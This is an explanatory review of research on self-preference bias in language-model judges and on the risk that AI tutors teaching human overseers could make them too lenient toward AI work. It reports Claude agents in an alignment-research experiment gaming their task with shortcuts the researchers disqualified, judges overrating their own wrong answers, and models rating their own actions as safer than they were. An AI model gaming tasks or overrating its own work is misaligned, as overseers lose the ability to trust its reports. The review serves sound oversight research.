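# Self-preference bias in AI evaluators as a warning for AI tutors

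## AI judges, AI tutors and the people who must check AI's work

Language models that grade work can show self-preference bias, which means they overrate their own output more than they overrate comparable work by others. Developers care about this bias because they routinely use language models to score other models, and a grader that favours its own kind of answer can distort a ranking or a training run.

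The bias may also matter for teaching. AI systems already tutor students, and some researchers hope they will teach experts too, possibly including overseers, who decide whether to trust an AI system or its research. An AI tutor that favors its own work might pass on its standards, and the overseers it taught would then be too lenient with the work they check. The size of the bias is still in dispute, and the idea that it would carry over from grading to teaching is mostly guesswork so far.

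### Three ways to use a model as a judge

A language-model judge is a language model used to score, rank or check work. The user puts the work and some instructions into a prompt, and the model writes a verdict. There are three usual formats, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a lab reports that a new training method cut a model's false answers from 12% to 8% on a test of 50 questions. Reviewer A comments that the method clearly makes the model more honest. Reviewer B points out that the improvement amounts to two answers, which could easily be luck.

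In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees both comments and picks the better one, which should be B. In direct scoring, the judge sees a single comment and rates it on a scale, say from 1 to 10. It might give B an 8, but unless the prompt describes what an 8 looks like, that standard comes from the model's training. In rubric grading, someone lists the criteria for quality, and the judge ticks the ones a comment meets. Here the criteria are whether the comment mentions the number of questions, considers chance, and proposes a further test. B meets two of the three and A meets none.

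A model judge has the least discretion when it grades with a rubric written by a person. It must still decide whether a vague sentence counts as considering chance, and it regains much of its discretion if it also drafts the criteria. Agreement with human graders also varies by subject. The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) reports that model judges grading teaching do not reproduce human labels on every dimension.

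### What an overseer has to judge

The general literature on human oversight makes the job sound a little like a control-room operator's. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists monitoring a system, detecting malfunctions and flagging inaccurate or discriminatory outputs, and says overseers might train to spot AI failures without being experts in the task itself. Overseeing AI research takes more than this, and an experiment in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) illustrates how much more.

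Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an alignment problem with a numerical score. The task was to get a strong model to learn as much as possible from a weaker model acting as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it performed as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude agents took five more days and reached 0.97.

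An overseer who receives that 0.97 score still has most of the work to do. The agents did not always solve the problem they were given. On maths tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On a coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program against some tests and used the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. The best method scored 0.94 on new maths tasks and 0.47 on coding, but brought no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic infers that the bottleneck in alignment research could shift from having ideas to evaluating them, and that people will have to inspect both results and methods. This was also a comparatively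 easy case, which the researchers chose because it had an objective score.

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic, makes a similar distinction in an essay on automating alignment research. An evaluator can look at an output or at the process that produced it. With a human colleague, the process offers a good deal of reassurance, because evaluators often have reason to think the colleague is trying to do good work. Such reasons may be harder to find with an AI system, so evaluators have to rely more on judging the output. Some outputs can be checked with experiments or proofs, but judging others, such as a safety argument (a reasoned case that a system is safe enough for a stated use), depends at least partly on people thinking and arguing. A bias in the overseer's standard would be corrected least in those cases.

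### Why AI might train the overseers

Few people can do this work. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, perhaps 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many did by 2025. The article adds that AI companies have effectively admitted they will have to hand safety work to AI.

People's remaining role would be to provide direction and judgement. The blog post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two pictures of that future. In the additive picture, human and AI research add together, and human effort counts for less as AI does more. In the multiplicative picture, human experts manage AI researchers and get more out of them the better they understand the subject. If the second picture is right, good judgement becomes most valuable when there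 is least time to acquire it, so a fast way of teaching it would be very valuable. One reader doubted this, expecting that supervisory skill would not stay a bottleneck for very long and that work on oversight methods would help more.

Some evidence suggests that machines can teach technical skills fast. Fletcher and Morrison (2014), in *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, assessed the Digital Tutor, a program that the US defence research agency DARPA built to train Navy computer technicians. Twelve sailors who had spent 16 weeks with it competed against twelve technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience. The sailors won the troubleshooting exercise with an effect size of 4.19 (researchers commonly call 0.8 large). They did not win the security exercise, and Fletcher and Morrison suspect this was because the developers had found no suitable human tutor to imitate for that subject.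 The Digital Tutor, which was not a language model, was based on the practice of people expert in both computing and one-to-one tutoring, so its standard of good work was a human one.

Language models now teach well, at least for exams. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 participants an hour of preparation for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, with an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. AI and human tutoring produced statistically equivalent gains, and AI tutoring added about 6 percentage points over no tutoring. In a British classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), students with AI-supported tutoring got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time, against 60.7% for students of unassisted human tutors, though the uncertainty intervals around those figures overlap. Unlike an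 exam, much of what an overseer judges has no answer key.

The closest thing to a proposal for teaching experts comes from Google DeepMind. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that models explain themselves in long conversations, working out what the user knows and teaching accordingly, so that people can keep understanding systems that might otherwise become too advanced for them. The models could also teach concepts that no human yet has. The paper imagines a chess system that works out what a player already understands and then sets puzzles just beyond that level. For high-stakes safety work, where a model might be deceptive, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues think methods that inspect a model's internals may fit better.

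The short post *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors* describes "AI pedagogy", the use of a model to tutor people on tasks where it outperforms them, and notes that suitable tasks are hard to find. Northcutt and colleagues use the term "recursive human self-improvement" for a cycle in which better teaching technology makes people more capable, and more capable people then make better use of the technology. Their study tested only the first of these steps. *Reflections on Lens Academy* is a learner's account of a six-week course on AI risk, in which an AI coach comments on written answers and points out where the reasoning is strong and where it could improve. The course does not aim to train researchers, but its coach is already showing newcomers to the field what good reasoning about AI risk looks like.

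The idea of having AI train the people who oversee AI research is a fairly natural extrapolation from a shortage of experts and a series of good results in tutoring, but nothing described above is a plan to do it.

### The circle

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) lists circularity first among the ways evaluation by language models can go wrong. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) compares it to a fifth-grader grading their own essays, because when the judge shares biases or training data with the system it evaluates, the score mixes up sounding like a language model with meeting the reader's need. The usual remedy is an independent check by human annotators, which *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends. AI tutoring could weaken that check, because people would learn the standard from the same kind of system they will use it to judge.

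One technique that Kim and colleagues discuss adds new words to a model's vocabulary for concepts that differ slightly from the human ones, such as "machine good" for the machine's notion of a good answer. Someone who learns to recognise "machine good" has learned something true and useful about the model, but it would become a problem if they started to think of it as simply "good".

Human professions are circular too. Physicists train the referees who will judge physicists' papers, but few people think this ruins physics. Experiments help prevent that, and so do differences among teachers. AI tutors may differ less. When Northcutt and colleagues checked tutoring transcripts for six teaching behaviours, the AI tutors clustered by model family, with no overlap between the families' ranges. The finding is only suggestive, because it concerns teaching style rather than standards of quality.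 But if a few model families taught most overseers, those overseers might share blind spots, and a second reviewer would then add less protection than expected.

### The argument in four premises

The worry comes apart into these steps:

1. AI judges favour their own work, or work like it, beyond its merit.
2. The same preference would show when they teach.
3. Learners would take it on and keep it.
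4. What they learned to favour would differ from what is sound.

Therefore AI-taught overseers would be too lenient towards AI work.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each has a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. Each premise also needs its own evidence, because a preference that appears when a model picks between two essays might disappear when the same model explains sampling error. On the third premise, *SafeTutors* (2026) lists over-trust in the AI's authority as a tutoring risk, but this does not establish how often learners over-trust the AI or for how long.

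The fourth premise is easy to overlook. AI-typical work has wording, structure, reasoning habits or choices of approach that are common in language-model output and less common in human work. Some of those features may accompany quality. If listing caveats tends to accompany careful reasoning, a learner who has come to like caveats has picked up a decent rule of thumb. The preference does harm when the feature and the quality don't occur together.

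"Too lenient" here means more lenient than the soundness of the work warrants. An AI-taught overseer might be somewhat lenient and still catch more errors than an untrained one or no overseer at all. So even if AI-taught overseers are too lenient, that would be a reason to train them differently and test them, but it would not settle whether AI should train overseers.

### Flattery, error and deception

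Self-preference is easy to confuse with sycophancy, in which a judge favours what the user seems to believe. The post *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* describes a hypothetical AI agent that knows a great deal about the minimum wage and tells politicians whatever suits the prevailing ideology. One can distinguish the two biases by keeping the work the same and changing the opinion that the user expresses, since only sycophancy changes with the opinion. A sycophantic tutor would confirm whatever standard the learner already had, while a self-preferring tutor would shift it.

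Self-preference is different from ordinary scoring error. Suppose an AI judge scores two essays that both deserve a 6, one it wrote and one a person wrote. If it gives both a 7, it is too generous but shows no self-preference. If it gives its own essay an 8 and the person's a 7, it shows a self-preference of one point.

The magazine Transformer describes a study in which language models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they were. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told the magazine that this need not be deceit: "That's what it actually thinks for that moment." Deceit would require a model to hold one assessment and report another. Carlsmith also treats failures of evaluation separately from scheming, in which a model works against its overseers in pursuit of power. An AI tutor could therefore pass every test for lying and still teach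 a skewed standard in good faith.

### Whether anyone has tested it

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have used an AI tutor to teach people and then measured how leniently they judge AI work without AI help. The closest experiments give people AI help while they check something. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), for example, participants rated the accuracy of AI-written sentences with access to an AI-generated fact-check.

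In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four two-choice questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could question a language model, knowing that it was usually but not always right. The model's answers were right on three questions in four. After the conversations participants got 71% right, so they would have done better to copy the model. They moved towards its answer even when it was wrong, though only about half as far as when it was right. In an exploratory analysis, reading arguments for both answers helped participants when the model was wrong.

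The second study is closer to tutoring. Two groups researched GPT-4's long answers online, and one also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups grew more confident in the answers after their research, including the wrong ones. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a model can teach people to catch its mistakes, but it is weak evidence about a learned preference. The models were old even in 2025, and the participants could see the model's answer throughout, so they may have just deferred to it. To test whether participants had learned a lasting standard, the researchers would have needed to have them judge new work without the model, including some written by people.

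## What self-preference is and how much of it is real

Researchers have studied the first premise, that AI judges favour their own work beyond its merit, far more than the other three. Their experiments use material like news summaries, exam questions and code. A model can appear to favour itself in these experiments without being biased towards its own work. Its answer may really be better, or it may judge that question poorly regardless of who wrote the answers. Early work did little to rule out either explanation, but much of the later research has tried to.

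### An experiment with news summaries

Much of the later work responds to an experiment in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The experiment used 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, both with human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (a small open model from Meta) each summarised the articles and then acted as judges.

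In one version, the judge compared two unlabeled summaries, its own and one by another model or a person, and chose the better one. In the other, it rated one summary at a time from 1 to 5. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible reply, which is a finer measure than the reply alone. When they swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%, so Llama 2 was mostly choosing by position. To correct for this, they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

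All three models tended to prefer their own summaries in the head-to-head comparisons, most strongly when a human had written the other summary. In the single ratings, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed some self-preference, while Llama 2 gave similar scores to every source.

Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings of quality to compare these verdicts with, but quality alone can't easily explain why the average probabilities that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own summaries added up to more than 1. If both models judged the same pairs in the same way, the total would be exactly 1. For example, if GPT-4 gave its own summaries 0.7, GPT-3.5 would give its own 0.3. If GPT-3.5 gave them 0.5 instead, the total would be 1.2, and for at least some articles both models must prefer their own summary.

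This suggests that there is some favouritism within a pair of models, but not which model is at fault or by how much. It also says nothing about the comparisons with human summaries, where the effect was largest, because no human judges took part. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that measuring undeserved preference would require ground truth about quality. (They also proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it, which is a separate question.)

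### When the model's own answer is better

GPT-4 may well have written better summaries than a small Llama model, in which case a fair judge would have voted for GPT-4. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using questions with checkable answers: 500 maths problems, a multiple-choice knowledge test called MMLU, and a set of short programming tasks. Eleven open models of various sizes compared their own answers with those of the same seven rival models.

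An answer key makes it possible to check whether a judge that votes for its own answer is right to do so. Self-preference is legitimate when the judge's own answer is the better one and illegitimate when it is the worse one. Chen and colleagues call the illegitimate kind harmful.

The models that were better at the tasks chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly correct. When Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose its own answer in maths comparisons where only one of the two answers was right, it was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases on maths and 73% on MMLU.

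Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose it had the right answer in 96 of 100 such comparisons and voted for itself in all 96. If it also voted for itself in 86% of the other four, about 96.5% of its votes for itself would be correct. A judge that voted for itself every time would score almost the same, 96%. So a high share of legitimate votes isn't evidence that a strong model can spot its own mistakes.

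Chen and colleagues also found that the stronger models had higher rates of harmful self-preference on maths and MMLU, though they made fewer mistakes to begin with. Having the judge reason step by step before its verdict lowered these rates.

### Separating favouritism from confusion

When a judge votes for its own wrong answer 86% of the time, some of the apparent bias may come from the difficulty of the questions. If a model got a question wrong, the question is probably hard for it, and it may be a poor judge of anybody's answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much apparent self-preference comes from this difficulty.

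They start with some accounting. Let Acc be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better than the rival's. A perfect judge would vote for itself exactly that often, so its bias is the share of votes it actually gives itself, minus Acc. Let LSP be how often it votes for itself when its answer is better, and ILSP how often it does so when its answer is worse. The judge's total vote for itself is then Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. Subtracting Acc and rearranging gives:

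bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term is unearned credit and the second is unrecognised merit. Suppose the judge's answer is better on 60 of 100 questions, so Acc is 0.6. With an LSP of 0.9, it votes for itself on 54 of those 60 and fails to on the other 6, so unrecognised merit is 0.06. With an ILSP of 0.4, it also votes for itself on 16 of the 40 questions where its answer isn't better, so unearned credit is 0.16. The bias is 0.10, because the judge votes for itself 70 times when it should have done so 60 times.

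Because the formula subtracts one kind of error from the other, a judge can make many errors and still have a bias of zero. If the judge in the example had overlooked 16 of its own good answers instead of 6, its bias would be zero even though 32 of its 100 verdicts would be wrong. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on ILSP, the source of all the unearned credit.

However, a high ILSP isn't enough to establish self-preference. A judge that tossed a coin would have an ILSP of 50%, yet it would vote for another model's wrong answers just as often as for its own.

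The control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is C, the judge answered B, and a rival model answered C. The judge compares the two answers and gives its own a 62% chance of being the better one. The researchers then replace the judge's answer with one from a third model that also got the question wrong, and keep the rival's correct answer. The judge compares again and gives the third model's answer 43%. The difference of 19 percentage points is the extra credit the judge gives to its own mistake. The other 43 points reflect poor judgement, because the judge would also have given them to another model's wrong answer.

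Roytburg and colleagues did this for every suitable question, asking in both orders and averaging over all available third models. They reproduced four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, only about 10% of the measured self-preference remained after the control, but roughly half of the judge-dataset combinations still showed a statistically significant effect.

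GPT-4's bias reversed on news summaries. It gave its own inferior summaries 49.2% on one news collection and 47.2% on the other, about 18 and 23 percentage points less than it gave other models' inferior summaries. This undercuts the best-known example of self-preference, but the control was weaker here than on exam questions. The substitute summaries came from newer models such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, so a substitute that lost to the rival's summary could still be better than GPT-4's. The comparison also included only 59 and 104 cases, and another language model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were inferior.

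The clearest remaining self-preference is on MMLU, where there is an answer key. The table shows the results for two families of judges.

| Judge | Questions it got wrong | Vote for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173 | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 111 | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66 | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
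| Qwen2.5-72B | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 210 | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 145 | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 109 | 46.8% | 7.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58 | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

In both families, the excess rises with the model's ability. The two best models keep about a third of their original bias, so the 10% average doesn't describe them well. But they have fewer wrong answers to overrate. On this test, Qwen2.5-72B made fewer mistakes than Qwen2.5-7B but was more likely to overrate each one. Multiplying the number of wrong answers by the excess gives about 10 undeserved votes for the 72B model and about 11 for the 7B model.

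The pattern is less consistent elsewhere. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 20 points, based on only 20 wrong answers, while Llama-3.3-70B had none. Step-by-step reasoning looked helpful in the uncontrolled results, but its effects here were also mixed. It reduced Llama-3.3-70B's excess on MMLU from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but on maths it raised Qwen2.5-14B's from slightly below zero to 18.4.

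A judge could favour its own wrong answer only because it is repeating a mistake. If it concludes that the answer is B, it will naturally choose an answer that says B. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only third-model answers that had reached the same wrong conclusion as the judge's. Averaged over maths, MMLU and code, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own version by about 13 points and Qwen2.5-72B by about 8, although Qwen2.5-14B showed no such preference. So at least some strong models favour their own answers for something beyond the conclusion.

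The control can't detect a general preference for AI-typical work, which matters for AI tutors. Both of the wrong answers it compares come from language models, so a judge with that preference would overrate both, and the subtraction would remove the effect. A small remainder is therefore evidence about a model's preference for itself over other models, but it is weak evidence about how the model rates AI work compared with human work.

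### Grading with a checklist

Grading with a rubric leaves a judge less discretion, so it might solve the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using twelve judges and three sets of tasks. On two of the sets, a computer could check whether the work met each criterion.

Self-preference can be measured using the criteria that a piece of work fails. The share of these that the judge wrongly marks as met is its overestimation rate. The judge's rate for its own work is then divided by its average rate for the work of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, 2 means the judge is twice as likely to wrongly mark a failed criterion as met in its own work, and below 1 means it is stricter with itself than with others.

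The first set of tasks, IFEval, has 541 prompts with simple instructions such as "no commas". Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but most were close enough to 1 that chance could explain them. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47, for instance, came from just 7 wrongly passed instructions out of 32 failures, and its uncertainty interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judge had to predict whether a program would pass each of several thousand tests. The differences were much larger here, as these six judges illustrate.

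| Judge | Overall accuracy | Own failures it passed | Unrelated models' failures it passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, at 97%, but it also had the largest bias. Its own programs failed only 337 tests, and it wrongly passed 128 of them, or 38%. Those errors hardly affect its accuracy, because it judged twelve models' programs on 5,685 tests each, and 128 is only 0.2% of the roughly 68,000 verdicts. An overseer who knew only its overall accuracy couldn't tell that it had passed more than a third of the failures in its own code. GPT-5 passed just 1.9% of other models' failures, which is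 partly why the ratio between the two rates is so large, at about 20. Llama 4 Maverick could never have a ratio above 2, because it passed more than half of every model's failures. The difference between the two rates is a useful check, and GPT-5 still comes out worst, at 36 percentage points to Maverick's 20.

Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's mistakes are just subtler than those of weaker programmers, and therefore harder to catch. They compared GPT-5 with one capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5 times as likely to pass its own failure as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and about 12 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen3 235B's. Subtlety probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though it could explain some of it, because two programs can fail the same test with different bugs. GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to pass failures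 by GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, as those by unrelated models, which suggests that a judge's preference can extend to closely related models.

The third set of tasks, HealthBench, is closer to what an overseer has to judge. It consists of 5,000 medical conversations with human-written criteria, some of them about subjective matters such as tone. GPT-5 had a ratio of 1.54 and gave itself a bonus of more than 4 points on a 100-point scale. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, gave itself almost 11. But several judges were stricter with themselves than with others, with ratios of 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.80 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.90 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

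HealthBench has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five AI judges instead. Using this panel understated the bias of at least two models. GPT-oss-120B was on the panel, and its ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 when the researchers left its model family out. GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

Checklists seem to help a little. On IFEval, self-preference was considerably worse when judges chose between two answers than when they checked criteria one by one. But direct scoring did about as well as the checklist. Giving GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more time to reason did not reduce the bias.

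### The newest models disagree

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) appears to have tested newer judges than any other study, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight models each answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst without knowing which model wrote which. For every answer, the study compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. If the others rank an answer 4.0 on average and the model that wrote it ranks it 2.8, that model has moved its own answer up by 1.2 places.

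All eight models moved their own answers up, by 1.22 places on average, including some whose answers were among the weakest. Confusion can't easily explain this, because a judge that ranked at random would place its own answer in the middle on average, moving a weak model's answer up but a strong model's down. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

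This experiment lacks a standard of merit that doesn't depend on AI judges. Suppose a model gives the most weight to thoroughness in medical answers. It will write thorough answers and rank thorough answers highly, so it will seem to favour itself even if it applies its standard with perfect consistency. Its standard might even be the better one. Whether the preference is bias or a consistently applied standard matters less when the model is a tutor, because the learner would pick up that standard either way.

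Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, reached a different conclusion with models only slightly older, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To remove the models' own wording from the test, they had ten models each pick 20 story ingredients, such as characters and events, from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeat this 30 times. The same models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Each model still had recognisable preferences, and a simple program could match a selection to the right model about half the time, compared with one time in ten by guessing.

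Seven of the ten judges gave higher average scores to their own selections, GPT-5.5 by 0.86 points. Much of this difference was deserved. Kimi K2.6, which had the largest gap, made selections that nearly every judge rated highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was almost zero, at 0.003 points. That figure excludes two judges that put more than four-fifths of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Including them raises it to 0.18. Judges also varied widely around the average, so some may favour their own selections while others underrate them.

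In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model". Selections labeled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher, no matter who had really made them, and all ten judges showed this effect. When Ansari and colleagues showed judges the names of the models that had written the answers, self-preference went down slightly. Perhaps a model's name and the words "your own" affect a judge differently, but neither experiment settles this.

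A third recent result is closer to that of Ansari and colleagues. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models that can read images to caption 4,500 pictures, then score their own and one another's captions. After the researchers adjusted for how generous each judge was and how good each model's captions were, all twelve models favoured their own. The method expresses each score relative to the spread of the other judges' scores, so it shows the direction of the bias better than its size.

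The experiments in which every judge favoured itself used ordinary writing, unlike the one in which the average effect disappeared. This might mean judges respond mainly to how their own text is worded, but the statistical methods also differ, and with so few studies it is hard to be sure.

### How far the first premise stands

The first premise is probably true of many capable models when they judge their own output, and false of some others. The strongest support comes from MMLU and LiveCodeBench, because an answer key showed that the work was wrong and the judge was harder on other models' wrong work than on its own. The evidence on the newest models comes from medical answers, where the judge's ratings could be checked only against those of other AI judges. It would be reasonable to expect some self-preference from a model of late 2026, but not to estimate how much.

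The variation between models is as important as the average. GPT-5 scored its own medical answers more generously, while Llama 4 Maverick marked its own down. Anyone choosing an AI tutor for overseers would therefore have to test that particular model on the kind of work it will teach. They should also look separately at cases where the model's own work is wrong, because good overall accuracy can hide a serious bias there.

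## Why a model favours its own output

A model might overrate its own work because it recognises the work as its own or finds the wording familiar. It might also favour features its work tends to have, or miss a fault because it would make the same mistake. These causes can act together, and no experiment has cleanly separated them. Which cause is at work matters for AI tutors because a person could learn some of these habits from a model but not others.

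### Recognising its own work

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from others' output. To test it, Panickssery and colleagues showed models pairs of unlabeled news summaries and asked each model which one it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could reliably pick out its own summaries only when a person had written the other one.

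The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 extra training in recognising their own summaries, using summaries of 500 articles labelled with the correct answers. Both models became more than 90% accurate. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries also tended to prefer them more strongly when asked which summary was better, and the relationship was roughly linear. The pattern held when the researchers trained the models on one news collection and tested them on the other.

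It seems unlikely that the models came to prefer their own summaries because the extra training had improved them, since judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training. Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. They take this as evidence that the link isn't a side effect of training for recognition. But it also means that recognition and preference can change together without any training in recognition, so something else might be changing both.

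Position bias could be part of the explanation. A model that always picks the first summary scores 0.5 on both questions once the researchers average the two orders. Any training that makes its choices depend more on the summaries' content can move both scores away from 0.5, although this doesn't explain why they would move in the same direction. Panickssery and colleagues describe their evidence for a causal link as initial.

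In a more recent test, which used rubric grading, Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each piece of work, then split each model's own work by whether the model had recognised it. On LiveCodeBench, the set of programming problems, the self-preference ratio (where 1 means no self-preference) was 1.88 for programs that the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. The gap was smaller on the medical conversations of HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78) and smaller still on the simple instructions of IFEval (1.16 and 1.09).

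The causation in the coding result could be reversed. A judge that rates a program as correct may be more likely to identify it as its own. The test also left out GPT-5, which had by far the largest bias on code.

Another approach is to make it harder for a model to recognise its own output and see whether the preference weakens. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) replaced only two words in a judge's answer with synonyms, which reduced recognition, especially in the more capable models. The researchers hoped that self-preference would fall too. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same reading-comprehension task, two of the three models they tested gave their own wrong answers less credit than other models' wrong answers. The task is therefore poorly suited to finding a cause of self-preference, at least in those two models.

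### Familiar wording

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed that models favour text that is predictable to them. A model's own text is usually very predictable to it, so it would favour that text even without recognising it as its own.

The standard measure of predictability is perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and perplexity summarises how well those probabilities anticipated a text. Suppose a model reads a two-word answer, and it had given the first word a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/16, and the perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. If the probabilities had been 1/10 and 1/40, the perplexity would have been 20. For a text of n words with probabilities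 p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Low perplexity means high familiarity. (In practice, models work with pieces of words as well as whole words.)

Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared replies from two models. They used perplexity to measure how familiar each reply was to six open models, then had those models judge the same pairs. Four of the six favoured the more familiar reply more strongly than people did. Their preference was much the same whether or not they had written one of the replies, which suggests that familiarity mattered more than authorship. But the researchers couldn't run this test on GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in their sample, because its perplexity figures were unavailable.

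If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the bias should disappear among equally familiar texts. Pombal and colleagues tested this by sorting the work each judge saw into four groups by perplexity. In the most familiar group, self-preference clearly remained for code (a ratio of 1.48 on LiveCodeBench), barely remained for medical answers (1.03 on HealthBench) and was absent for simple instructions (0.94 on IFEval). The other three groups contained too little of the judges' own work to be informative. The test is rough because a judge's own work might still be the most familiar within its group.

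Research on a different bias also suggests that familiarity has a limited role. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied judges that prefer answers in English, expecting that this might be simply because English is more familiar to the models. For the judge they examined most closely, the correlation between preference and perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. It also leaned towards English when the difference in perplexity was the same.

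Chae and colleagues also argue against familiarity as the explanation. In their experiment with story ingredients, each model made characteristic choices that should have been familiar to it, but on average the judges didn't favour their own choices. The sentences were ready-made, so the experiment tested only familiar choices of content, and familiar wording could still matter.

### A taste for certain features

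Some self-preference looks like ordinary taste. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that, as a language model, it couldn't see the objects around the user, then gave its list. GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 both preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

Neither answer contained an obvious error. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that when two answers are about equally good, an advanced model may choose the one that better fits the policies it has learned to follow. GPT-4 would then presumably rate the same disclaimer highly in anyone's answer. It would seem to favour itself because it writes such disclaimers more often than others do.

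If a model favours its own output because of taste, it should also favour the output of similar models, and it often does. Ansari and colleagues found that models judging medical answers favoured models from their own family about as much as they favoured themselves. The researchers suggest that the cause may be a shared style or a shared preference for certain kinds of evidence. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier research in which judges favoured models that function similarly to them.

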